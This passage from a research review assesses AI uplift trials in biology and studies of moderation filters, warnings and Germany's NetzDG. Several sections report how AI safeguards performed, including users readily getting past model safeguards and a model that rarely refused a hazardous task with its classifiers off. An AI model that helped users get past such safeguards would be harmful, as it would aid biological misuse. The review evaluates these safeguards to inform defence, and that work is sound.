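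The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were in. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.

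### Larger gains on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested tasks that people do entirely on a computer and got a very different result. They gave 57 novices hard problems from eight sets of test questions relevant to biosecurity, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, novices with only the internet got about 5% right, and those with AI models got over 17%.

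The team describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' chance of success divided by their chance of failure. The ratio of the success rates is nearer 3.4, which would put the ceiling at about 70%. That ceiling applies only to correct answers, and someone who answers correctly is still far from having a weapon.

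The gap between the two studies is probably due mostly to their different tasks. Better models can't explain much of it, since both studies used the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. A novice can copy a correct answer from a model without understanding it, and on many of Zhang's tests the models alone scored higher than novices using them. Growing a healthy cell culture also takes hands-on work that a novice can't copy from a model. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique should look like.

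The novices in the laboratory trial also had to work out what to ask a model, whereas Zhang's novices received complete questions written by experts. On one programming task about DNA fragments, Zhang's novices scored 0.78 on average with AI models and 0.17 without. Yet assembling DNA was the only task in the laboratory trial at which the AI group did worse.

Zhang's sample was also smaller and less typical. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each usually did one coding task. Some participants in both groups already had experience testing or prompting language models. These features make the exact ratio uncertain, but they probably don't explain an effect this large.

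On one of the eight test sets, the AI group did no better than the internet group, scoring 0.53 against 0.58. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper for the task, so nobody needed help finding it. The comparison has other flaws, including an instruction left out by accident and some refusals by the models. If Zhang and colleagues are right, part of the models' value on the other tests came from finding information, and people who already had the right source would gain less from them.

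### Safeguards in the computer study

Unlike Hong's participants, Zhang's participants with AI access used models with safeguards, and 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards did little to hinder dangerous use. Their conclusion implies that r in the formula, the share of harmful requests blocked, was low, so the filters would have fallen far short of the ceiling.

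This is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure r. The figure comes mostly from participants' written comments, which the team analysed partly with language models, and a participant who didn't mention a refusal may still have had one. The participants were answering test questions, many of which a filter may have been right to allow. Only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, the model with the strictest safeguards, which came out halfway through the study. Anthropic released it under a higher safety level partly because of its own uplift trials.

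Tests of newer models suggest that developers have closed some of these gaps. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's current flagship model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Every version with the full safeguards refused a hazardous test task throughout. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused it, so at that stage the protection depended almost entirely on the classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. However, the test was fixed, and determined users may find requests that it doesn't include.

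### Planning trials from 2024 to 2026

In the earliest trials, participants wrote plans. In 2024, the research organisation RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The chatbots were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the trial measured the effect of the help that got past their safeguards.

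OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 the same year included 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and used a research version of the model that refused less. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

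Anthropic later ran several trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet access, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. People with Claude wrote better plans, but in the results Anthropic published in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the 2025 trial had 8 to 10 people per group, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, evidently not counting OpenAI's from 2024.

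A trial with ten people per group can detect only very large effects. If the outcome were simply success or failure and 20% of the control group succeeded, the other group would need a success rate of about 73% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Graded scores provide more information, but a few unusually able people could still change the result.

Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In a late-2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two more trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. Nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, reports that the protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures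 for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Opus 4.6.

The 1.97 is a ratio of marks, so using it in the ceiling formula would be a mistake. A protocol that earns twice the marks may be no more likely to work if one remaining error ruins it. Fixing that error could take someone from no chance of success to a good one while barely changing the mark.

Anthropic uses such trials, along with expert testing and automated tests, to decide how strong its filters should be. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It did not think the model had crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the equivalent finding for Mythos 5.1, objects that the human evaluations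 may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. That is very little evidence in either direction for a decision with these stakes.

### How far the results have aged

Both of the larger studies tested mid-2025 models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Developers released four leading models while that trial was running, according to Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who wrote about it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

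The trial's own records give the best indication of what newer models would change. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that needs no laboratory skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 as requesting the right ones. But many of those 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

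Up to 41% of people who got the first part right also succeeded at the hands-on part. This suggests that lack of manual skill is a smaller obstacle than the headline result implied. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, and that they handle badly written requests better.

If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would be roughly 1.8 and the ceiling a little over 40%. The original trial implied a ceiling no higher than zero for this task. However, 41% may be too high for the people who didn't choose correctly the first time, because those who did were probably more able in general.

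Practice with AI might also increase uplift. Righetti says trials like this one may underestimate how much models can help people, because many participants may be slow to learn how to use them, but adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials' estimates are too high or too low. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have been able to diagnose a problem from a photograph. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice would have helped.

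Automation could make manual skill matter less. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems doing biology with software tools, leading models matched or beat human experts. One model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. For now, though, working scientists seem to face the same gap between computer work and laboratory work as the novices did. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

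The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expect only slow change. After learning the 2025 results, they gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Their earlier forecasts had been far too high, and what Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts suggests that the new ones may be too low. The 30% ceiling is probably too low for current models, but measuring by how much would require another trial.

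The forecasters also estimated how a larger effect in the laboratory would change the risk outside it. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI models and 5% without, the ceiling on laboratory successes would be 80%, and their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus slightly more than double the risk they expected. That seems sensible, since an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory skill, and their definition included accidental leaks.

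### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some biosecurity writers object that these trials should test people with training rather than novices. Trained people know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to succeed would then add its filters too late. Past attackers have had such training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at a US Army laboratory.

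The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a pathogen, regardless of training. That would mean 300 would-be attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. If AI raised each expert's chance of success by 30 percentage points, it would add 0.06 expected successful attacks. Raising each novice's chance by 0.02 percentage points would add the same number.

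A laboratory trial could never detect a change of 0.02 points, so a null result among novices can't rule one out. But the reply also depends on novices having some real chance of finishing a whole project. If they almost always fail at several separate stages, better advice on one stage may not improve their chance of finishing. The assumption of equal intent is also doubtful, since a group that wants to attack can recruit or train the people it needs, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

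There is little evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from AI access. In OpenAI's trial, experts improved more than students, but neither improvement was clearly distinguishable from chance. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI access on how well participants grew cells, but all their participants were novices, so they could compare only small differences in experience. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also leaves open the possibility that uplift depends on expertise.

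The two sides are partly answering different questions. To decide when a filter is needed, a developer should watch trained people, because they will probably show the effect first. To estimate how many attacks the filter would avert, the developer also needs to know how many people are in each group and how likely they are to try. The risk ratio alone is a poor guide to the number of attacks averted. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, a perfect filter could prevent 80% of novices' successes, or 4 per 1,000 attempts. If AI raises a trained person's chance from 40% to 60%, the filter could prevent only 33% of trained people's successes, but that is 200 per 1,000 attempts.

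People with partial training may matter most. A biology graduate who lacks one particular skill is more common than a virologist and much closer to success than a novice, and a model may be able to supply that skill. No large laboratory trial has tested this group. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects them to be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

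## Experiments that switch filters and warnings on or off

The uplift trials varied people's access to an AI model. Other researchers have varied the filter itself, or a warning shown in its place, and recorded what people did next. Most of these studies took place on social media and pornography sites, which have filtered content for longer than AI services have. The possible outcomes range from what people see, to what they click and later post, to whether anyone gets hurt, but hardly any of the studies measure the last of these.

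### Deleting comments and hiding them

Facebook scores comments by how likely they are to break its rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, it hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied regression discontinuity at both thresholds, using 412 million comments that US adults posted in the summer of 2022.

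The outcome measured was users' later posts, in particular how many of their comments Facebook hid or deleted. Among users with no recent violations whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold, Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per user in the following week. Having a comment deleted reduced this number by about half. The table gives the effect on these users over longer periods.

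| Days after the deletion | Change in posts and comments written | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.19 |

The middle column matters because people who post less will also break fewer rules. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment with social media feeds, found that users shared less toxic content mainly because they viewed fewer posts. A smaller part of the drop came from users becoming less likely to share toxic posts. On Facebook, users seem to have gone back to posting about as much as before while still breaking fewer rules. But these figures are running totals, and about three-fifths of the four-week reduction in violations happened in the first week, so deletion may deter people for days rather than months.

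Deletion also affected other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment prevented about 0.95 later violations, compared with the 1.5 that similar threads typically had. Most of that reduction came from people other than the comment's author. In longer threads, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether deletion had an effect. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author or on the thread.

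One explanation for the difference is that deletion comes with a warning, while hiding is silent. The study can't test this, because Facebook never deleted a comment without warning its author. Facebook would also have hidden the deleted comments anyway, so the study doesn't show what deletion achieves compared with doing nothing. The outcome counts only violations that Facebook caught, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped making them.

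*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials of silent hiding on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, each with 100,000 users. The first filter hid an offensive comment only after someone had reported it, by which time many people had already read it, and it cut views of such comments by 12%. The second scored posts and comments as soon as users wrote them, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter had a significant effect on how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive content they wrote.

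Grüning and Katsaros's conclusion that silent filtering hides content without changing behaviour is broader than their trials support. In the second trial, the control group saw only about one offensive post for every 1,700 posts they viewed, so even a near-perfect filter barely changed anyone's feed. Users also wrote very few offensive comments. The paper puts the smallest reliably detectable effect at 0.02 standard deviations, which for offensive comments is a change of roughly half, so a fall of a quarter could easily have gone unnoticed.

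### Hiding hostile posts from readers

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the treatment and got a different result in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For 391 of them, chosen at random, the extension hid Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts and comments that a classifier predicted more than 30% of readers would call toxic. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of the content the sites served to these users' browsers, and the average toxicity of what they saw was 73% lower than in the control group.

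The average toxicity of their own posts also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension didn't filter those posts. The team concludes that toxicity is contagious. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Nextdoor trials, where the filter removed far less than 1% of what people saw. An average toxicity score can also detect small changes that a count of offensive posts would miss.

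The extension worked only on computers, and participants did around two-fifths of their Twitter and Facebook browsing on other devices. People in the treatment group also spent 9% less time on Facebook and 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. The extension hid nothing on those sites, so people may have seen some of the toxic content there that it had hidden elsewhere.

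In a gentler intervention, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to different feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to posts from people who post constantly. It reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, but it changed several things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of toxicity.

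The study that comes closest to measuring injury found that hiding toxic posts made people feel worse. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. It cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to almost nothing. Participants answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression before and after. Hiding toxic content raised their combined symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 on a 27-point depression scale. The filter also raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale, which was about 31% at the start, by 12 percentage points.

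The experiment also hid posts at random for part of the control group, at roughly the same rate, and this had no effect on their symptoms. So the harm seems to come from hiding toxic posts in particular rather than from hiding posts in general. Loneliness also rose by 0.34 standard deviations when toxic posts were hidden. The researchers suggest that hostile posts often come from friends or the reader's own political side, and that people who stop seeing them feel cut off from the conversation.

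This surprising result comes from a single trial and needs repeating. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, the main analysis includes only the 664 who used the extension and completed the later survey. Dropout was similar in both groups, which makes bias less likely, but people who stayed may differ from those who left. The questionnaires measure symptoms, and the team left out the standard question about suicidal thoughts for ethical reasons. Only readers took the surveys, and a filter could make them slightly more anxious while still protecting the people hostile posts target. In the earlier formula, this result belongs among the harms that a filter causes, which developers rarely try to measure.

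### Warnings in front of illegal material

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) tested warnings, which leave the decision to the user, on a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The study randomly divided 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to visit the site into three groups. The first group went straight to the landing page, and 60% tried to enter the site. The second group first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal, and 43% tried to enter. The third group saw the warning with an animation, and 38% tried to enter.

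The text warning therefore deterred more than a quarter of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter. If the groups were about the same size, the further 5 points from the animation could easily be due to chance.

These trials measure clicks on a decoy site, because researchers can't offer people real child abuse images. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, tested warnings on 419 people seeking a site that claimed to show "barely legal" pornography. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) describes a trial with a similar decoy, which tested deterrent warnings and offers of help on 474 young men. Based on the 2021 and 2022 trials, CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to crime prevention, rates such warnings "Effective". That rating is about whether people click "enter". The trials don't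 show whether the men who turned back went to another site, or whether someone determined to find abuse images would react the same way.

Pornhub has shown warnings to people making real searches. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, says the site keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms. In a UK trial, people who searched for one of these terms saw a warning that the behaviour was illegal and a chatbot that directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous counselling service. The charity's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* reports that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023.

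University of Tasmania researchers evaluated the trial and reported a statistically significant downward trend in searches for abuse material (University of Tasmania, 2024). Most sessions that triggered a warning had no further such searches. The foundation, which had helped develop the chatbot, commissioned the evaluation.

This evidence is much weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because there was no comparison group of people who made the same searches without a warning. The evaluators' slides, *reThink Chatbot*, report that most sessions contained only one such search, and nobody knows how many of those sessions would have stopped at one without a warning. The downward trend could also mean that users had learned which words to avoid, or had gone to other sites. The headline of WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* overstates the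 result, because the article counts 4.4 million warnings, and one person can trigger many.

Contact with the counselling service is the outcome most closely tied to harm, because a person who gets help might stop offending. The evaluators traced about 68 calls and chats to the chatbot, or one for every 41,000 times it appeared. Because the service is anonymous, it would be hard to find out whether the people who made contact stopped offending.

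### Home filters and what teenagers see

*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) reports two surveys about the filters that parents use at home. Neither survey randomly assigned filters to households, but they are useful alongside the experiments because teenagers reported what they had seen anywhere online, while the social media trials mostly count what people see on the filtered service. A home filter could block every pornographic site and still make little difference if a teenager sees the same videos on a friend's phone.

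The first survey used data from 2010 on 13,176 pairs of parents and children across Europe and Turkey. In homes with filters, 16% of the children had seen sexual images online in the past year, compared with 23% in homes without. If the filters caused that gap, about 15 households would have to use a filter to keep one child from seeing such images. Przybylski and Nash had decided that a filter was worthwhile only if that number was below 10.

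The second survey covered 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and their parents, and its analysis plan was published in advance. About 39% of the teenagers had seen sexual images in the past six months, whether or not their parents used a filter. Teenagers in homes with filters were twice as likely to have seen violent pornography (14% against 7%).

Some parents probably installed a filter because they had found out that their child was watching violent pornography, or were worried that they would. This is more likely than filters making teenagers watch it. If filters are more common in homes where the risk is higher, the equal rates for sexual images in general could hide a real benefit. Przybylski and Nash call filters "entirely ineffective", but a survey of this kind can't establish that. Their earlier study, based on 1,030 home interviews, also found that filters did not reduce bad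 experiences online, as the Oxford Internet Institute reports, but it has the same weakness. Przybylski and Nash ask for randomised trials. Offering free filters to a random half of families could settle the matter fairly cheaply.

### Varying an AI model's safety instructions

Researchers testing AI systems can follow people further, by asking them later whether they acted on an answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this with 2,302 UK residents in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group discussed hobbies, and everyone else discussed a question about health, work or relationships. For the advice conversations, the team randomly varied three features of the model's instructions, including how much they stressed safety.

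Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, so harmful advice could have had consequences. The safety instructions had no detectable effect on how many people followed the advice or how often the model wrote something harmful.

However, every group also had a filter. A separate classifier checked each of the model's replies, and the system replaced any flagged as harmful with a newly generated one before the participant saw it. The trial therefore compares safety instructions with minimal ones, with the same filter on both. The team counted flags before replacing the replies, so the trial can show whether the instructions change what the model writes. It can also show whether they change what people do after a filtered conversation, but not what the filter prevented, because no participant talked to the model without it.

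The trial suggests that such a filter affects few people. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all the model's replies might have been harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one. If they had switched off the filter for a random half of the sample, about 11 people would have received one. Even if a quarter of those 11 had come to harm, the roughly three cases would be too few to distinguish from chance. These counts leave out any harmful replies that the classifier missed. They also come from single conversations with members of the general public, since the team chose for ethical and safety reasons not to study people in crisis or heavy users.

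Other chatbot trials have varied features that have little to do with safety filters. For example, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness. It randomised whether people used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had, but did not vary how the model handled dangerous requests.

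### From behaviour on the service to harm outside it

Filters reduce how much harmful content people see on the service that uses them. They seem more likely to change what people do when the user knows about them. Deletion with a warning reduced later violations on Facebook, and warnings kept some men out of a decoy site, but silently hiding comments had no detectable effect on the people who wrote them. The main exception is the browser extension, which seems to have made people's posts milder without their noticing it, but it hid far more content than the Nextdoor filters did. A chatbot's refusal is visible, so it may deter some people as a warning does, but a determined user who sees it also knows to try different wording.

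These experiments don't show how much harm a filter prevents off the platform. Facebook's deletions halved later violations in the first week, but assaults would fall by half only if the people who stopped posting threats were as likely to attack someone as the people who carried on. They were probably less likely to, since someone who stops after one warning may have been venting. A person planning an attack has other reasons to keep posting, or to stop posting and carry out the attack quietly.

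Even the largest of these trials were far too small and short to detect an effect on severe harm. At the US suicide rate, each group of 50,000 people in the second Nextdoor trial would have had about one suicide in its 60 days, so the trial could not have detected the effect of even a filter that prevented every suicide.

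## Laws and site closures whose offline effects were measured

A national law affects far more people than any of those trials, so its effect on violence might be large enough to see in crime records. But governments don't apply laws at random, so researchers must compare people or places that a law affected to different degrees. They have done this for a German law on illegal posts, which may have reduced attacks on refugees. They have also studied American websites that carried sex workers' advertisements, where the concern is that the sites protected women and closing them did harm.

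### Germany's law on illegal posts

More than a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and online abuse and physical attacks followed. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, first asked social media companies to remove illegal hate speech voluntarily. A youth protection group then tested them by reporting about 200 illegal posts on each platform. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) reports that YouTube removed 90%, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Maas used these figures to argue for the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG).

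Germany's NetzDG became law in October 2017, and fines were possible from January 2018. It covered social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. When a user reported a post, the company had 24 hours to remove it if it was obviously illegal, and usually a week in less clear cases. Companies that systematically failed to do this risked fines of up to €50 million. The law applied only to content that was already criminal in Germany, such as incitement to hatred (The Future of Free Speech, 2023). Companies didn't have to search for illegal posts or stop users from uploading them again. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram were exempt.

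The NetzDG is a weaker measure than an automatic filter, because it works only after somebody has read a post and complained. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21.2% of the posts reported under the law, and Twitter removed 10.8%. The law's true effect on removals was probably larger, because Echikson and Knodt found that Facebook made the official complaint form hard to use and preferred to remove posts under its own rules, which carried less legal risk. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) reports that only one fine had taken legal effect by September 2021, for errors in one of Facebook's compliance reports. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the NetzDG, and Germany now enforces the EU act through a national act (Lexology, 2026).

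### Hateful posts before and after the law

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, looked for effects on what people posted and on how often refugees were attacked. To study the posts, they collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing "Flüchtling", the German word for refugee. They scored each tweet's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, the Google classifier that Ofcom tested. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41, and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.8.

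The law should have most affected the users who posted the most hateful content, so the team compared these users with everyone else before and after October 2017. The team identified these users in two ways. Among users whose earlier tweets were in the top quarter for toxicity, the average toxicity score fell by 19%. Among followers of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against refugees, it fell by 5%.

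The 5% figure is probably the better guide, because regression to the mean could explain part of the 19%. Some users would have landed in the top quarter because, by chance, they posted a few unusually angry tweets before the law, and their later tweets would have been milder even without it. The usual check for parallel trends can't rule this out. The team used the whole period before the law to select these users, so their scores would stay high throughout that period and drop as soon as it ended. AfD followers don't have this problem, because the team selected them by whom they followed, not by what they wrote.

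Both figures also rely on tweets collected afterwards, which exclude any that Twitter had already deleted. A fall in toxicity could mean that people wrote fewer hateful tweets or only that Twitter removed more of them. The difference may not matter much for violence if Twitter deleted the tweets quickly, since a deleted tweet can't incite anyone. But the data also exclude tweets that stayed up for six days and reached thousands of people, so toxicity probably fell less in the tweets people read than in those that survived.

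Andres and Slivko compared Germany with Austria. The two countries share a language and had the same Twitter rules, but only Germany had the NetzDG. They randomly sampled 5,500 followers of the AfD and 5,500 of the Austrian Freedom Party, a similar party, and kept the 1,337 people who had posted original tweets and whose country they could establish. After the law took effect, the German users posted about 10% fewer hateful tweets about migration and religion than if they had followed the Austrian trend. That is roughly one fewer insulting tweet per person every two months.

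Andres and Slivko call this a lower bound, partly because the law also seems to have affected users outside Germany. They found no change in tweets on other subjects, whereas Jiménez Durán and colleagues found one among their highly toxic users, which is another reason to suspect some regression to the mean in that group. Still, both studies found that the law modestly reduced hateful tweets about migrants, even though they used different comparison groups. Andres and Slivko studied only online speech, so the evidence about violence comes from Jiménez Durán and colleagues.

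### Attacks on refugees

To measure offline effects, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a list of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019, compiled by two German non-profits, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl. About three-quarters of the list came from police data. It included 7,814 cases of property damage and similar offences, 1,693 assaults and 153 arson attacks. The researchers matched each incident to one of 4,466 municipalities.

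The law applied everywhere in Germany, so no municipality could serve as an untreated control group. Instead, the team estimated how much hateful content the residents of each municipality had been seeing. They found 34,389 people who had interacted with the AfD's Facebook page by October 2017, worked out by hand where each one lived, and calculated the number per 10,000 residents, which averaged about 3. If online hate leads to attacks and the law reduced online hate, attacks should have fallen most in the municipalities with the most of these users per resident.

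Incidents fell by 1% relative to other places for each standard deviation of exposure, or roughly 2 more followers per 10,000 residents. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers allowed for differences in the AfD's vote share, general Facebook use, broadband access and the number of refugees. Measuring exposure by AfD followers on Twitter gave almost the same result. Assaults fell as well as property damage, so the result is less likely to come from changes in how people report minor incidents.

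This design has a major advantage over the platform experiments in the previous section because it counts attacks regardless of where the attackers got their ideas or made their plans. If a group had moved from Facebook to Telegram, its attacks would still be in the data.

### Other explanations for the fall

Attacks were already becoming less common across Germany. The study's totals imply that the average municipality had about 0.19 incidents per quarter before the law and about 0.10 after it. A general decline like this can distort the comparison, because places with more AfD followers already had more attacks. The most exposed 25% of municipalities averaged eight times as many incidents as the least exposed 25%. If attacks had halved everywhere for reasons unrelated to the law, the most exposed places would have had the largest falls in absolute numbers, and the law would have seemed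 to work.

The best evidence against this explanation is that the exposed municipalities followed much the same trend as the others when attacks dropped after a spike in early 2016, well before October 2017. Attacks fell further in the exposed municipalities only after the law, and the difference lasted for the remaining two years of data. The refugee crisis had also begun to recede about eighteen months before the law, when arrivals slowed sharply after the European Union made a deal with Turkey in March 2016.

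The federal election of September 2017 is harder to rule out as an explanation. The study's post-law period starts in October, days after the election and three months before any company could be fined. The researchers point out that attacks rose, relative to other places, where the AfD had won more votes, so a general cooling-off in right-wing areas can't explain the result. But the AfD also campaigned on Facebook, and people who followed its page would have seen more of that campaign than people who only voted for the party. If the page became less inflammatory after the election, attacks might have fallen most in the same places, those where the page had more followers, even without the law.

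The size of the effect is also unclear, because two versions of the analysis gave very different estimates. When the researchers used simple counts of incidents, each standard deviation of exposure went with 0.022 fewer incidents per quarter, which is about 12% of the average before the law. Their other estimate, a fall of 1%, seems plausible beside a 5% fall in the toxicity of AfD followers' tweets, as they argue, but it comes from transforming the counts with the inverse hyperbolic sine. A change of 0.01 on that scale means a change of about 1% only when the counts are large, because the function then behaves like a logarithm. Close to zero it behaves more like a simple count, and most municipalities had no incidents in a typical quarter.

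A 12% fall is harder to believe than a 1% fall. Müller and Schwarz had earlier found that one standard deviation more AfD Facebook users was associated with a 10% higher chance of an attack in a given week. A law that removed only some of the hateful posts should not have a larger effect than the posts themselves. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the law may have changed Facebook more than Twitter, where the team measured toxicity. Even so, part of the fall probably has another cause.

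### Germany compared with other countries

The researchers also estimated the law's effect on all violent hate crimes, not only those against refugees. They compared Germany with a synthetic control, an average of other countries weighted to match Germany's record from 2009 to 2016. Each year after the law, Germany had 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 people than this average. That is about 250 fewer nationwide, or about a sixth of the number recorded in 2016. As a check, they repeated the calculation for homicides, which the law should not have affected much, and found no clear change.

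To judge whether 250 could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis as if each of the 21 comparison countries had passed the law instead. Germany showed the strongest fall, relative to how closely each country's synthetic control had matched it beforehand. Ranking first out of 22 gives a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But this test counts only falls. Counting unexpected rises too gives a p-value of 0.227, far too high to rule out chance. The estimate also depends on which comparison countries are included, and leaving out one particular country cut it by more than half, to the equivalent of about 120 crimes a year.

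Lithuania makes up 55% of the synthetic Germany, but removing it makes the estimated effect slightly larger, so the result doesn't depend on Lithuania alone. A more serious problem is that Germany's hate crimes doubled between 2014 and 2016 as refugees arrived. A weighted average of other countries can match that rise even if their hate crimes rose for different reasons. In that case, it might not match Germany's later decline as the refugee crisis passed, and the estimate would wrongly include that decline as an effect of the law.

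The table sets out the main estimates from both studies.

| Study | Outcome | Estimated change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | Toxicity of highly toxic users' tweets about refugees | −19% | Regression to the mean |
| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | Toxicity of AfD followers' tweets about refugees | −5% | Includes only surviving tweets |
| Andres and Slivko | Hateful tweets by German right-wing users | −10% | Small sample, and speech only |
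| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | Anti-refugee incidents, per standard deviation of exposure | −1%, or −12% using counts | Election just before the cut-off |
| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | Violent hate crimes in Germany | About −250 a year | Sensitive to the choice of countries |

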